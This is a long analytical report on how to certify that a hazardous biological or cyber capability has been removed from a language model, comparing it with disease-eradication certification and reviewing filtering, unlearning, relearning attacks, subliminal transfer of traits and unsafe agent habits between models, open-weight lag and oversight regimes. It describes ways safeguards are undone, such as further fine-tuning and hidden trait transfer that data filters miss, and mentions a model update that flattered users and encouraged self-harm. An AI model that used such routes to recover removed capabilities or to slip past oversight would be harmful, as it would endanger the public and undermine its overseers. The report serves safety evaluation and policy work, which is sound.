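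For a removal claim, the counterpart of design prevalence is the smallest increase the certifier is unwilling to miss in someone's chance of completing a harmful task. The certifier has to specify the task, the person's skills and what that person could do without the model. A model that gives one correct answer in 100 may be useless to a novice but valuable to an expert who can recognize the correct answer.

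Polio certifiers have some guidance from biology, because transmission dies out below a certain level of infection, even if nobody knows exactly what that level is. There is no similar level below which a model's help to attackers dies out, so the certifier has to decide how much help is acceptable by working back from the consequences. These depend on how many people might try an attack and how much damage one success would do. If 1,000 people attempted an attack over the years a model was in use, and the model raised each person's chance of success from 1% to 1.1%, we would expect one additional successful attack.

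No practical trial could detect an effect this small. By the usual statistical standards, organisers would need nearly 15,000 people in each group to detect a rise in success from 10% to 11%, and more than 160,000 to detect a rise from 1% to 1.1%. A strict certifier therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a score below a low threshold on questions or laboratory planning tasks, and explain why a model scoring that low could not give the help in question.

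A looser threshold makes certification easier but can give false reassurance, as a looser design prevalence would have done in Nigeria. Evaluators should set the threshold before they test, because afterwards they can nearly always find one that the model passes.

### What changes while the model stays the same

Each month without a polio case is new evidence that the virus is gone, because any remaining virus has had another month to cause one. A model's weights do not change unless someone changes them, so a month without testing adds no evidence that the capability is gone. Other people's ability to extract the capability does change, however. For example, hand-written attacks got past RMU the year it came out.

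More computing power can also reveal abilities in an existing model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per task, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The same models scored substantially higher on several benchmarks, including advanced mathematics, and newer models generally reached higher scores at the large budgets. In half of the main runs, the evaluators told the model whether each answer was right, which an attacker often could not do.

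Most of the authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has seen the same effect in computer security. One of its tests is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that no model it tested could finish the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance kept rising with the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. An evaluator who stopped at a few million tokens would have recorded a failure that reflected the budget more than the model's ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a capability claim applies only to a test configuration if it omits how the evaluators drew the capability out.

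A user can also connect an old model to newer tools and models, which are improving quickly. AISI measures progress by the length of the security tasks that the best models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports a later estimate of the doubling time: 67 to 91 days with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and 40 to 50 days with 50 million. These figures compare successive models, so they don't measure how fast the evidence about one fixed model goes out of date. The large revisions are also a reason to distrust any precise forecast.

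### Expiry by date, by event or by effort

The simplest rule gives every certificate an end date. To choose one, the certifier needs an estimate of h, the chance in any month that someone finds a way to recover the capability. If nobody retests the model, confidence after t months is

$$F_t = F_0\,(1-h)^t$$

If confidence starts at 97.5% and h, the monthly risk of return, is 1 in 1,000, confidence takes 26 months to fall to 95%. If h is 1 in 100, it takes less than three months. Nightingale and colleagues could justify assuming a low monthly risk that polio would return to Nigeria, because the virus was endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. For a model, h is a guess, so any expiry date is about as arbitrary as the original two-year rule for smallpox, though a fixed date at least guarantees that someone checks the model again.

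A certificate could instead lapse after certain events, such as when someone publishes a new technique for recovering removed knowledge, modifies the model, or widens access to it. Modifications matter because even harmless fine-tuning or compression can bring removed knowledge back. Access widens when, for example, a developer connects the model to new tools or releases its weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which one developer treats any single attempt to measure a capability as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and promises to reassess as techniques change.

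Modifications and changes in access are easy to spot while the developer controls the model. New techniques are harder to spot because an attacker who finds one has good reason to keep it secret. Someone also has to decide promptly whether an event counts. Applying even the clear criterion for measles to the United States took months. Gradual changes, such as cheaper computing, may never produce an identifiable event.

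An effort rule states how hard the evaluators tried, for instance that 300 million tokens of further training did not restore the capability. McFadyen and colleagues recommend something similar for evaluations in general, which they think should report capability at a range of computing budgets instead of a single score. The certificate stays useful as long as the evaluators' effort exceeds what a relevant attacker could afford. If the cost of a given amount of effort halves every T years, that margin lasts for

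$$t = T \log_2 \frac{B}{A}$$

where B is the effort tested and A is what the attacker can afford now. A 16-fold margin would last four years if costs halved every year, but only one year if they halved every three months.

This rule makes the best use of the evidence because it limits the certificate to what the evaluators established. Its weakness is that effort has no single unit. A test may involve a lot of further training but little expert time, and a new method may need almost none of the computing power that the evaluators used. A certificate that states the effort tested should therefore also lapse when such a method appears, and an end date would cover changes that nobody noticed.

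When a certificate for a private model expires, the developer can switch the filters back on and restrict access until somebody has retested it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies, so the expiry can only serve as a warning. Before release, evaluators would therefore need to test an open-weight model against the effort attackers could make at any time while the model might still be in use.

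## Where can removed knowledge survive or return from?

Even if a model passes every test because it has really lost a capability, the capability can return from outside the model, as Guinea worm returned to Cameroon from Chad. Possible sources include old copies of the model, documents it can read and other models that help to train it.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, separate everything that a removal request covers from the part that the operator can change and inspect. In their framework, a removal succeeds only if

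$$V_{p,a,h} \le \epsilon_p \quad \text{for every } p,\ a \text{ and } h$$

where V measures how much influence the removed knowledge still has, and ε is a limit that somebody sets before the test. The letter p stands for a path by which the knowledge can reach a user, such as the weights, a search index or a saved conversation. The letter a stands for the kind of access or attack, and h for the time since the removal. A failed inspection on any required path rules out a pass. A path that nobody can inspect leaves the claim unsupported, and another company's assurance that it has deleted its copy does not count as verification.

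| Reservoir | Who controls it | Who can inspect it | Best available response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoints and internal versions | The developer | The developer and any auditors it admits | Destroy or guard |
| Text that a filter set aside | The developer and its suppliers | The same companies and any auditors they admit | Destroy or guard |
| Public literature | Publishers, libraries and websites | Anyone | Monitor |
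| Released weights and their derivatives | Everyone who has a copy | Anyone for public copies, only the owner for private ones | Monitor |
| Connected documents, search tools and memory | Whoever runs the system | Whoever runs the system | Guard on the developer's own service, monitor elsewhere |
| Outputs of other models | Whoever collects them for training | The same company and any auditors it admits | Guard |
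| General knowledge that the model was allowed to keep | The developer, until it releases the weights | Anyone who can test the model | Monitor |

### Copies and data in the developer's hands

The original model, which has the capability, still exists after unlearning unless the developer deletes it. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made at intervals during training, so that they can resume after a fault. Loading the original model, or any checkpoint from after it learned the subject, recovers the knowledge without an attack.

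A model trained on filtered text has no such history, but researchers usually also train an unfiltered twin to measure the filter's effect. O'Brien and colleagues published theirs along with the filtered models, which was reasonable because they had trained it only until it could answer half of the hazardous biology questions. An unfiltered twin of a frontier model would be much more dangerous.

People outside the company sometimes use versions of a model with fewer safeguards. In April 2026 SecureBio, an organisation that tests what models know about biology, had a week's access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filter for biological content switched off. Evaluators need such access to measure the model rather than its filter, but the inventory should include each of these versions.

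Destroying every old version would be safest, but evaluators need a model with the capability as a positive control. Developers therefore face the same choice as the governments that hold the smallpox virus, and any copy they keep needs security that matches its capabilities. An auditor can check every copy on the developer's list, but nobody can prove that the list is complete, as the forgotten smallpox vials in Maryland showed.

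Removed knowledge can also survive in the text that filtering takes out, which is a sorted collection of hazardous documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that an attacker's main obstacle is getting good training material. If so, stealing this collection could remove that obstacle. Developers still have reasons to keep it. DETER, for example, trains the model against the removed documents, and a developer can use them to build its next filter. Other organisations may hold similar material. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes delivering datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics for developers' filters.

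*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines models that learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected their work on other proteins, but further training on the excluded data restored the lost performance with little compute. The study concludes that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that somebody may also have to control access to the models or the data.

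A developer can control the removed data only if it isn't already public. Much of the text filtered out of a chatbot's training data comes from websites and journals, which the developer can't destroy. The developer can still guard its own sorted collection, so an attacker would have to find the documents and judge which ones are useful. That takes expertise, though AI models may make it easier.

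### Copies that nobody can recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a private model, and outside evaluators found that the update made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a model-hosting website. Removing it from the site would make it harder to find but would not affect copies already downloaded.

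A developer has to remove a hazardous capability before first releasing a model openly. If it publishes a model with the capability and a year later publishes a better one without it, attackers can go on using the older model. The claim about the new model may be true, but the removal does not reduce the help already available. A certifier should check what the developer's earlier open models could do before deciding how much a new removal reduces risk.

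Modified versions of an open-weight model are harder to track than the original. Users fine-tune or otherwise change the model and pass it on, often to people in other countries who change it again. Casper and colleagues point out that these long chains make it difficult to say who is responsible for a harmful version. They also expect that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so a developer can at best make undoing it burdensome.

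Certifiers could at least test the most popular derivatives on public sites. If several had regained a removed capability, that would be clear evidence that the removal had not lasted. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that it had lasted, because someone who restored a weapons capability on purpose would have little reason to publish the result.

### Documents the model can read

A model can use information it hasn't learned if it is given that information when asked for help. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 summaries of scientific papers on the removed subject. They had another model write a multiple-choice question about each summary, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the summary and trivial with it. They then asked their models each question with and without the summary.

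The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when they could read the summary. Adding circuit breaking, the safeguard that scrambles activations, largely stopped the filtered models from answering, even though the summary contained the answer. But no combination of defences worked when the experimenters trained the model further on the subject and then showed it the summary.

The test was easy by design. Finding an answer in a single paragraph takes reading comprehension, whereas planning a laboratory project requires combining many documents and noticing when they conflict. The result shows that a filtered model can still use a hazardous document. The test did not establish whether a filtered model with access to a library of documents is as useful to an attacker as a model that learned the subject in training, which matters more for certification.

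The user in this test already had the right document, but many assistants now come with a search tool that can find it for them. Xu and colleagues list other places where removed information can survive in a working system, including document indexes, long-term memories, temporary caches and records of past interactions. If an assistant saved a detailed answer last month and its developer applies unlearning today, the new model could read the old answer from memory and repeat it.

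A developer running its own service can clear the memory, block certain searches and check that both measures work, but users of an open-weight model can connect any documents and tools they like. Evaluators should therefore test a private system with its tools switched on, and test an open-weight model with added tools an attacker would probably use.

Some of those tools supply abilities as well as facts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, may increasingly coordinate specialised biological programs, from planning an experiment to running automated laboratory equipment. It says this could make biological capabilities more accessible. A language model that lacks an ability could then still identify which program to run for it, and a test of the model's weights alone would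 miss this.

### Training on another model's outputs

Developers often train one model (the student) on text that another model (the teacher) wrote. If the teacher's answers discuss the removed subject, the student can learn it from them, though a filter for hazardous text can look for such answers. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, a kind of transfer that such a filter would miss.

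Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers, and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student never saw the instruction about the animal, but when they asked for its favourite animal, it named the teacher's more often than it had before fine-tuning.

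The effect was fragile. It appeared when Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed, but vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. In one experiment, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, and in 12.9% when the test used no system prompt.

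The teacher and student usually have to be closely related models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes the transfer as happening between models that share base weights, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found it substantially weaker between different models. A proof cited in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. If two models start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation, on any data, cannot move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective.

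*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also followed one harmless trait through ten generations of students, all built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The trait weakened sharply in the first generation and slowly after that. If the trend continued, an internal probe would still pick up 45% of the teacher's signal after 100 generations. Ten generations are too few to show whether the signal would eventually disappear.

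Checking training data one record at a time may miss unsafe habits that a model could learn from it. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that AI agents could pick up such habits from cleaned records of another agent's work. The habits may come from the pattern of which records remain after cleaning. If so, an inspector could approve every record and still miss that pattern. The experiments could not establish how the habits were passed on.

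These studies tracked preferences and habits. A preference is a slight bias, whereas a laboratory procedure consists of many separate facts, so the transfer of a preference for wolves through lists of numbers is weak evidence about whether weapons knowledge could transfer the same way. The most worrying case is an unlearned model and its original, because their weights are very similar. If a developer repaired the unlearned model's general abilities by training it on the original's answers, even to harmless questions, this training might pull its weights back towards the state in which it had the knowledge. Starting the student from random weights, as in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, avoids the similarity between models that subliminal learning seems to need.

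Developers could test whether removed knowledge can return through unrelated data by adapting the design of *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026). In that design, the experimenter trains a teacher model on a benchmark's questions, then trains a student model only on the teacher's number sequences or its answers to unrelated prompts. If the student improves on the benchmark, knowledge has passed through data that does not mention it. To test a removal claim, developers would use the model from before the removal as the teacher and a benchmark on the removed subject.

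### Working it out from permitted knowledge

No filter can remove all the text from which a hazardous fact could be inferred. A model trained on the distances from an unnamed city to Madrid, Berlin and Rome can infer that the city is Paris, even if no training text says so. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models were surprisingly good at such inferences. They consider it an open question whether a dangerous capability could emerge this way from text that a realistic filter had approved.

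Results from specialised biological models are mixed. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reported that leaving certain viruses out of a genome model's training data did not reliably keep related abilities out of the model. The protein study is more encouraging because its models needed data from a virus family to become proficient with it, and skill with other families did not readily carry over. Both studies tested models that predict biological sequences, so their results are a poor guide to a chatbot that can reason through a problem in words for hours.

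Casper and colleagues interpret the research as showing that filtering out a whole field of science gives more durable protection than filtering out a niche topic. One likely reason is that when only a niche topic is removed, the model still learns about closely related topics, so it has less to reconstruct. A developer can therefore make reconstruction harder by removing more of the surrounding science, but this also makes the model less useful to legitimate biologists.

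Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. If a developer trains two generations of models on the same filtered text, only the second might be able to work out what is missing. Evaluators would therefore have to test each generation again, on whole tasks as well as separate facts. They can only monitor for this kind of recovery, because preventing it would mean removing ordinary biology knowledge too.

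### What one removal achieves while others keep the capability

Anyone who wants a capability can look for a model that still has it. The value of one developer's removal therefore depends on how soon an equally capable model becomes available without it, and open-weight models are the hardest to control. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* all estimate the lag by looking for earlier closed models with similar scores:

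| Estimate | Type of ability | Lag of the leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days (177 for the best American one) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Computer security | 4–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in computer security had narrowed. The measured lag also depends on the test. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

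A model can lag much further in one capability than its general scores suggest. The open-weight model Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights were released. In July 2026, British and American government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on the cyber assessment, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). None of these figures measures help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities.

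There is a good case that one developer's removal achieves little. If a company removes a capability from its private model and somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same capability six months later, the removal has delayed a patient attacker by six months. The delay may be shorter when the capability is removed from an open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 84 days ahead of the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, on Raschka's measure. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had lacked some capability that depends on general ability, attackers could have used Ergo instead and been set back by at most about three months.

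A model that trails the frontier can still do harm. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in computer security, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. An attacker can then run the model without renting computers from a company that might notice the misuse.

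A delay can be useful because it gives defenders what AISI calls "preparation time", in which those with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar help. A few months help a lot in computer security, where a company can often repair software in days or weeks. They help less against a biological attack, because vaccines and protective equipment take longer to develop and distribute. The delay also grows if several leading developers remove the same capability, since it then lasts until the first capable developer declines to do so.

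Reducing the number of sources also helps, as it did with the laboratories that held variola. Suppose ten companies each keep a private model with a hazardous capability, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If seven of the ten remove the capability and destroy the old versions, the chance falls to about 14%.

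Each removal leaves one fewer model with the capability that could leak or be released. That benefit largely disappears once someone publishes an open-weight model with the capability, because attackers then don't need to steal one. After that, another developer's removal mainly denies attackers a more capable or more convenient model.

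## Who checks removal claims now, and what do the rules ask for?

No organisation certifies that an AI model has lost a hazardous capability. The developer usually checks its own claim, sometimes with testers it has invited. Governments in Europe and the United States have arrangements for testing dangerous capabilities, but none of these arrangements sets a standard for removal.

### What developers have claimed

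OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model the company released in August 2025. OpenAI reports filtering the training text for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with a filter it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. The company claims that the finished model falls below the level it calls High, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and that the model would stay below that level even if an attacker trained it further. It does not claim that the filter removed any particular ability.

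OpenAI tested this by acting as an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired answers, first to make the model comply with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. They also trained it to search the web, answer biology questions and find errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols.

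The retrained model answered written questions about biology well but fell short of experts at fixing faulty protocols. One test used 52 protocols that scientists had written from their own laboratory work. Every model OpenAI tested scored below 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists with PhDs. On a multiple-choice test of practical know-how, every model beat the corresponding expert score of 63%. The finding that gpt-oss was below High therefore depended largely on the protocol test and on the model's inability to read images.

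These results do not show that the filter worked. OpenAI had also cut several collections of biology text by about half. Wallace and colleagues tried to measure the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a private model of similar general ability that had learned from more biology text. After the same training against refusals, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

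Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering. But the comparison tested the halving, which leaves a model plenty of biology to learn from, rather than the removal of hazardous documents. Wallace and colleagues also took the result as a hint that attackers would gain little at first from training gpt-oss on more biology text. They did not test this, although most studies of relearning use that kind of training.

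SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the method as outside reviewers. OpenAI gave them an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour session for questions. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. SecureBio also tested the retrained model, which on average scored about as well as o3, a private model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and reached the official conclusion.

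This was a much better test for an open-weight model than questioning the released version, but it covered one kind of attack, and the company that wanted to release the model ran it. As a second reason for the release, OpenAI said that existing open-weight models were nearly as capable in biology. Two of those models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the assessment, too late for SecureBio to include them, so OpenAI alone did that part of the comparison.

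Anthropic has reported a filtering experiment but no removal claim about a model it sells. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

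The unfiltered model had so little knowledge of these subjects that the experiment could not show much. Chen and colleagues also chose the reported filter setting from several they had tried. They left the effect of further training to future work, and they mention no test by anyone outside Anthropic.

They tested several classifiers on artificial documents, and the most accurate was a large model given written instructions. But when they added it as a second check on real training text, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the model trained without filtering. They suspect the artificial documents were too unlike real ones. So a developer who reports only how accurately its filter sorts documents has not shown what the trained model failed to learn.

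Anthropic has also tried to limit its models' computer security skills. In a blog post about Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by ITPro, the company wrote that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". The next model, Opus 4.8, was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most security tests when Anthropic ran it without safeguards. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for the model after that, Claude Opus 5, that it did not deliberately train the model on security tasks. Opus 5 still wrote full working attacks on an old version of the Firefox browser's code in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8.

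Anthropic attributes such skills to general improvement. Leaving out special training is a weaker measure than filtering or unlearning, and nobody at Anthropic called it removal. But the result shows that developers can conclude little about a model's abilities from what they chose not to train it to do.

Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to filter their training data, but Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* study, has written that he has not seen much from them about filtering.

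Researchers can overstate removal too. In a statement published by the University of Oxford (2025), Stephen Casper of AISI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, said its filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The study supports a narrower claim, since it stopped at about 300 million tokens of further training and found that the filtered models could use hazardous text in a prompt. Anyone can test the stronger claim because the researchers published their models, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can test its filtered models this way.

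### How the industry's own forum rates these methods

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) groups data filtering, unlearning and distillation as "capability limitation". Its other classes are training a model to behave well, detecting and blocking misuse, controlling access, and helping other organisations defend themselves. The forum represents leading developers, so its reservations about their methods are more credible than an endorsement would be.

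The forum warns that models can relearn what was removed and that users can supply hazardous text in a prompt. Both warnings are consistent with the experiments on filtered and unlearned models. The forum recommends combining filtering with other safeguards, and lists unlearning and distillation only as "exploratory methods". It reports that developers rely more on measures they take after deployment, because they can apply and assess those more reliably.

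### What follows from a finding that the model cannot do it

The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process that its members' safety frameworks typically follow. The developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. The second stage begins only if the model crosses that threshold, and the developer then has to add safeguards, test them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

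A developer can make a removal claim at either stage, and the stage affects how much the developer has to prove. A developer that counts filtering as a safeguard has to assess how well it works, but one that filters the data first and then finds the model below the threshold never has to show that the filtering had any effect. OpenAI's finding about gpt-oss was of the second kind.

In a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, this is called an inability argument. The developer lists the ways the model could contribute to a disaster and picks tasks for which an attacker would need help. It then shows that the model fails those tasks even when skilled evaluators try to make it succeed. Finally, it must argue that a model that fails them could not help an attacker in some other way. If the argument holds, the developer doesn't need refusals, filters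 or monitoring for that danger, but without them, a mistake in the argument leaves no other protection.

The developers that added safeguards as a precaution in 2025 chose not to make this argument. O'Brien and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's about ChatGPT Agent, both private models.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5 shows how much judgement an inability finding can involve. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, and applies safeguards to match. It also concluded that Opus 5 falls below the next threshold, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. However, Opus 5 passed the marks of notable capability that Anthropic had set for two automated tests relevant to that threshold. In one test, on designing RNA sequences, the mark was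 the 75th percentile of 57 human specialists.

Anthropic regards such tests as necessary but insufficient signs of danger, so passing them did not prove that the model was dangerous. It gave weight to evidence that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, was better at long projects. In one experiment, each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another, because it got stuck checking its own work.

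This is relevant evidence that question-and-answer tests would have missed. But it comes from three runs, and a user with better software might be able to stop a model from checking its work endlessly. Anthropic also ran no trials with people and no sessions with expert testers, because it judged Opus 5 to be no more capable than Mythos 5. It thus used the two models' relative ability both as a reason to test less and as part of its conclusion.

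Anthropic placed Opus 5 below Mythos 5 on computer security, where Mythos 5 had managed 221 of the 250 Firefox attacks. But AISI, an outside assessor, found the two "similarly capable" at attacking small, weakly defended company networks, and Opus 5 completed one simulated attack in 8 of 10 attempts. Both findings may be right, because writing a browser attack is only one of the skills an intruder uses. Reporting only the browser test would have made the gap between the models look wider than it was on AISI's networks.

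### What the European code asks for

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, lists data filtering as a possible safeguard and calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. The code comes closer to a rule about removal than any other arrangement described here, but it contains no test for whether a capability has been removed.

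Besides testing a model themselves, signatories must have it tested by qualified independent evaluators of their choosing. A developer is exempt if it searched early and found nobody suitable, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It is also exempt if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. A developer could try to use a removal claim to qualify for this second exemption and so avoid the outside testing that the claim needs.

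The code is stronger on what happens after release. In its report to the Commission's AI Office, a developer must explain why the risk is acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must update the report if it has good reason to think the explanation no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or better evaluation methods have appeared. It must generally send an update on its most capable models every six months. Signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards.

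The AI Act lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could end access to a private model within hours, but not to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### What the United States asks for

Federal arrangements in the United States are voluntary. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes the accord's four parts. Each company sets up internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology,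 puts a dedicated team in charge of them, appoints an external auditor to verify that they work, and has an independent board committee review the auditor's reports.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies agreed in December to each hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They may therefore hire auditors a month before they have the standards the auditors are supposed to apply. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

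The auditors' task also differs from checking a removal claim, because they are to check a company's controls. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as wanting controls that keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor might examine a data filter if the company listed it as a control. Testing whether the model still had the knowledge to make a weapon would be a separate task, which few auditing firms could do without help from biologists.

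A 2026 executive order sets up a voluntary framework for government access to unreleased models. Companies can give officials access for 30 days before release to look for cybersecurity threats, as the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* explains. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to consider allowing for up to 30 days in their release schedules. A month is enough for many security tests, but it is short for a laboratory trial with people or for building a positive control.

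Congress may replace some of this with law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals, none of which had passed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, which could give those evaluators better access than any current arrangement. Most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

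### Who chooses, what they see, and what happens if they were wrong

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor? | What access does the assessor get? | Were the criteria fixed beforehand? | Can the finding be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's review of gpt-oss | OpenAI | Unpublished details of the method; SecureBio also tested the retrained model | Partly: the definition of High was, but OpenAI added a test during the review | Yes, but the weights cannot be |
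| AISI's tests of Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, by sharing the model | Early versions, with AISI free to decide what to test | AISI used its own tests, with no pass mark in its published findings | Yes, and Anthropic could then restrict the model |
| EU code of practice | The developer | After release, the most capable version and one with the fewest safeguards | Yes, by the developer | Yes, through compulsory updates |
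| White House accord | Each company | Not specified in the announced terms | No, the standards come after the auditor | No procedure announced |

In all four arrangements, the developer decides which outsider sees an unreleased model. WHO, by contrast, asked Indonesia's neighbours to nominate members of its smallpox commission because those countries had the most to lose from a false finding. None of the AI arrangements gives a place to comparable parties, such as a health agency that would have to deal with an attack or a rival laboratory with no stake in the launch.

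Outside reviewers do not always have both access and independence. AISI is a government body with its own tests, and Anthropic published its findings word for word. But AISI saw early versions of Opus 5, and Anthropic ran most of the model's evaluations in-house. The reviewers of gpt-oss saw unpublished details of how OpenAI had retrained the model, but OpenAI chose the reviewers and decided which of their recommendations to follow, adopting half.

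Some of this may improve soon. The companies that signed the accord plan to meet regularly to work out common standards. Deutscher notes that a start-up, AIUC, released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, drawing on advice from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms, so the advice came mostly from organisations that build or buy the models.

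## What should a standard for declaring a capability removed require?

Xu and colleagues, who track every path by which removed knowledge can reach a user, have published the fullest scheme for judging a removal claim. They ask for six kinds of evidence:

- Efficacy: the removed knowledge has much less influence than before.
- Specificity: knowledge outside the target is unchanged.
- Utility: the model still does its ordinary work.
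- Robustness: attempts to recover the knowledge fail.
- Persistence: the removal lasts through later updates and use.
- Completeness: the tests cover every component and path that the claim includes.

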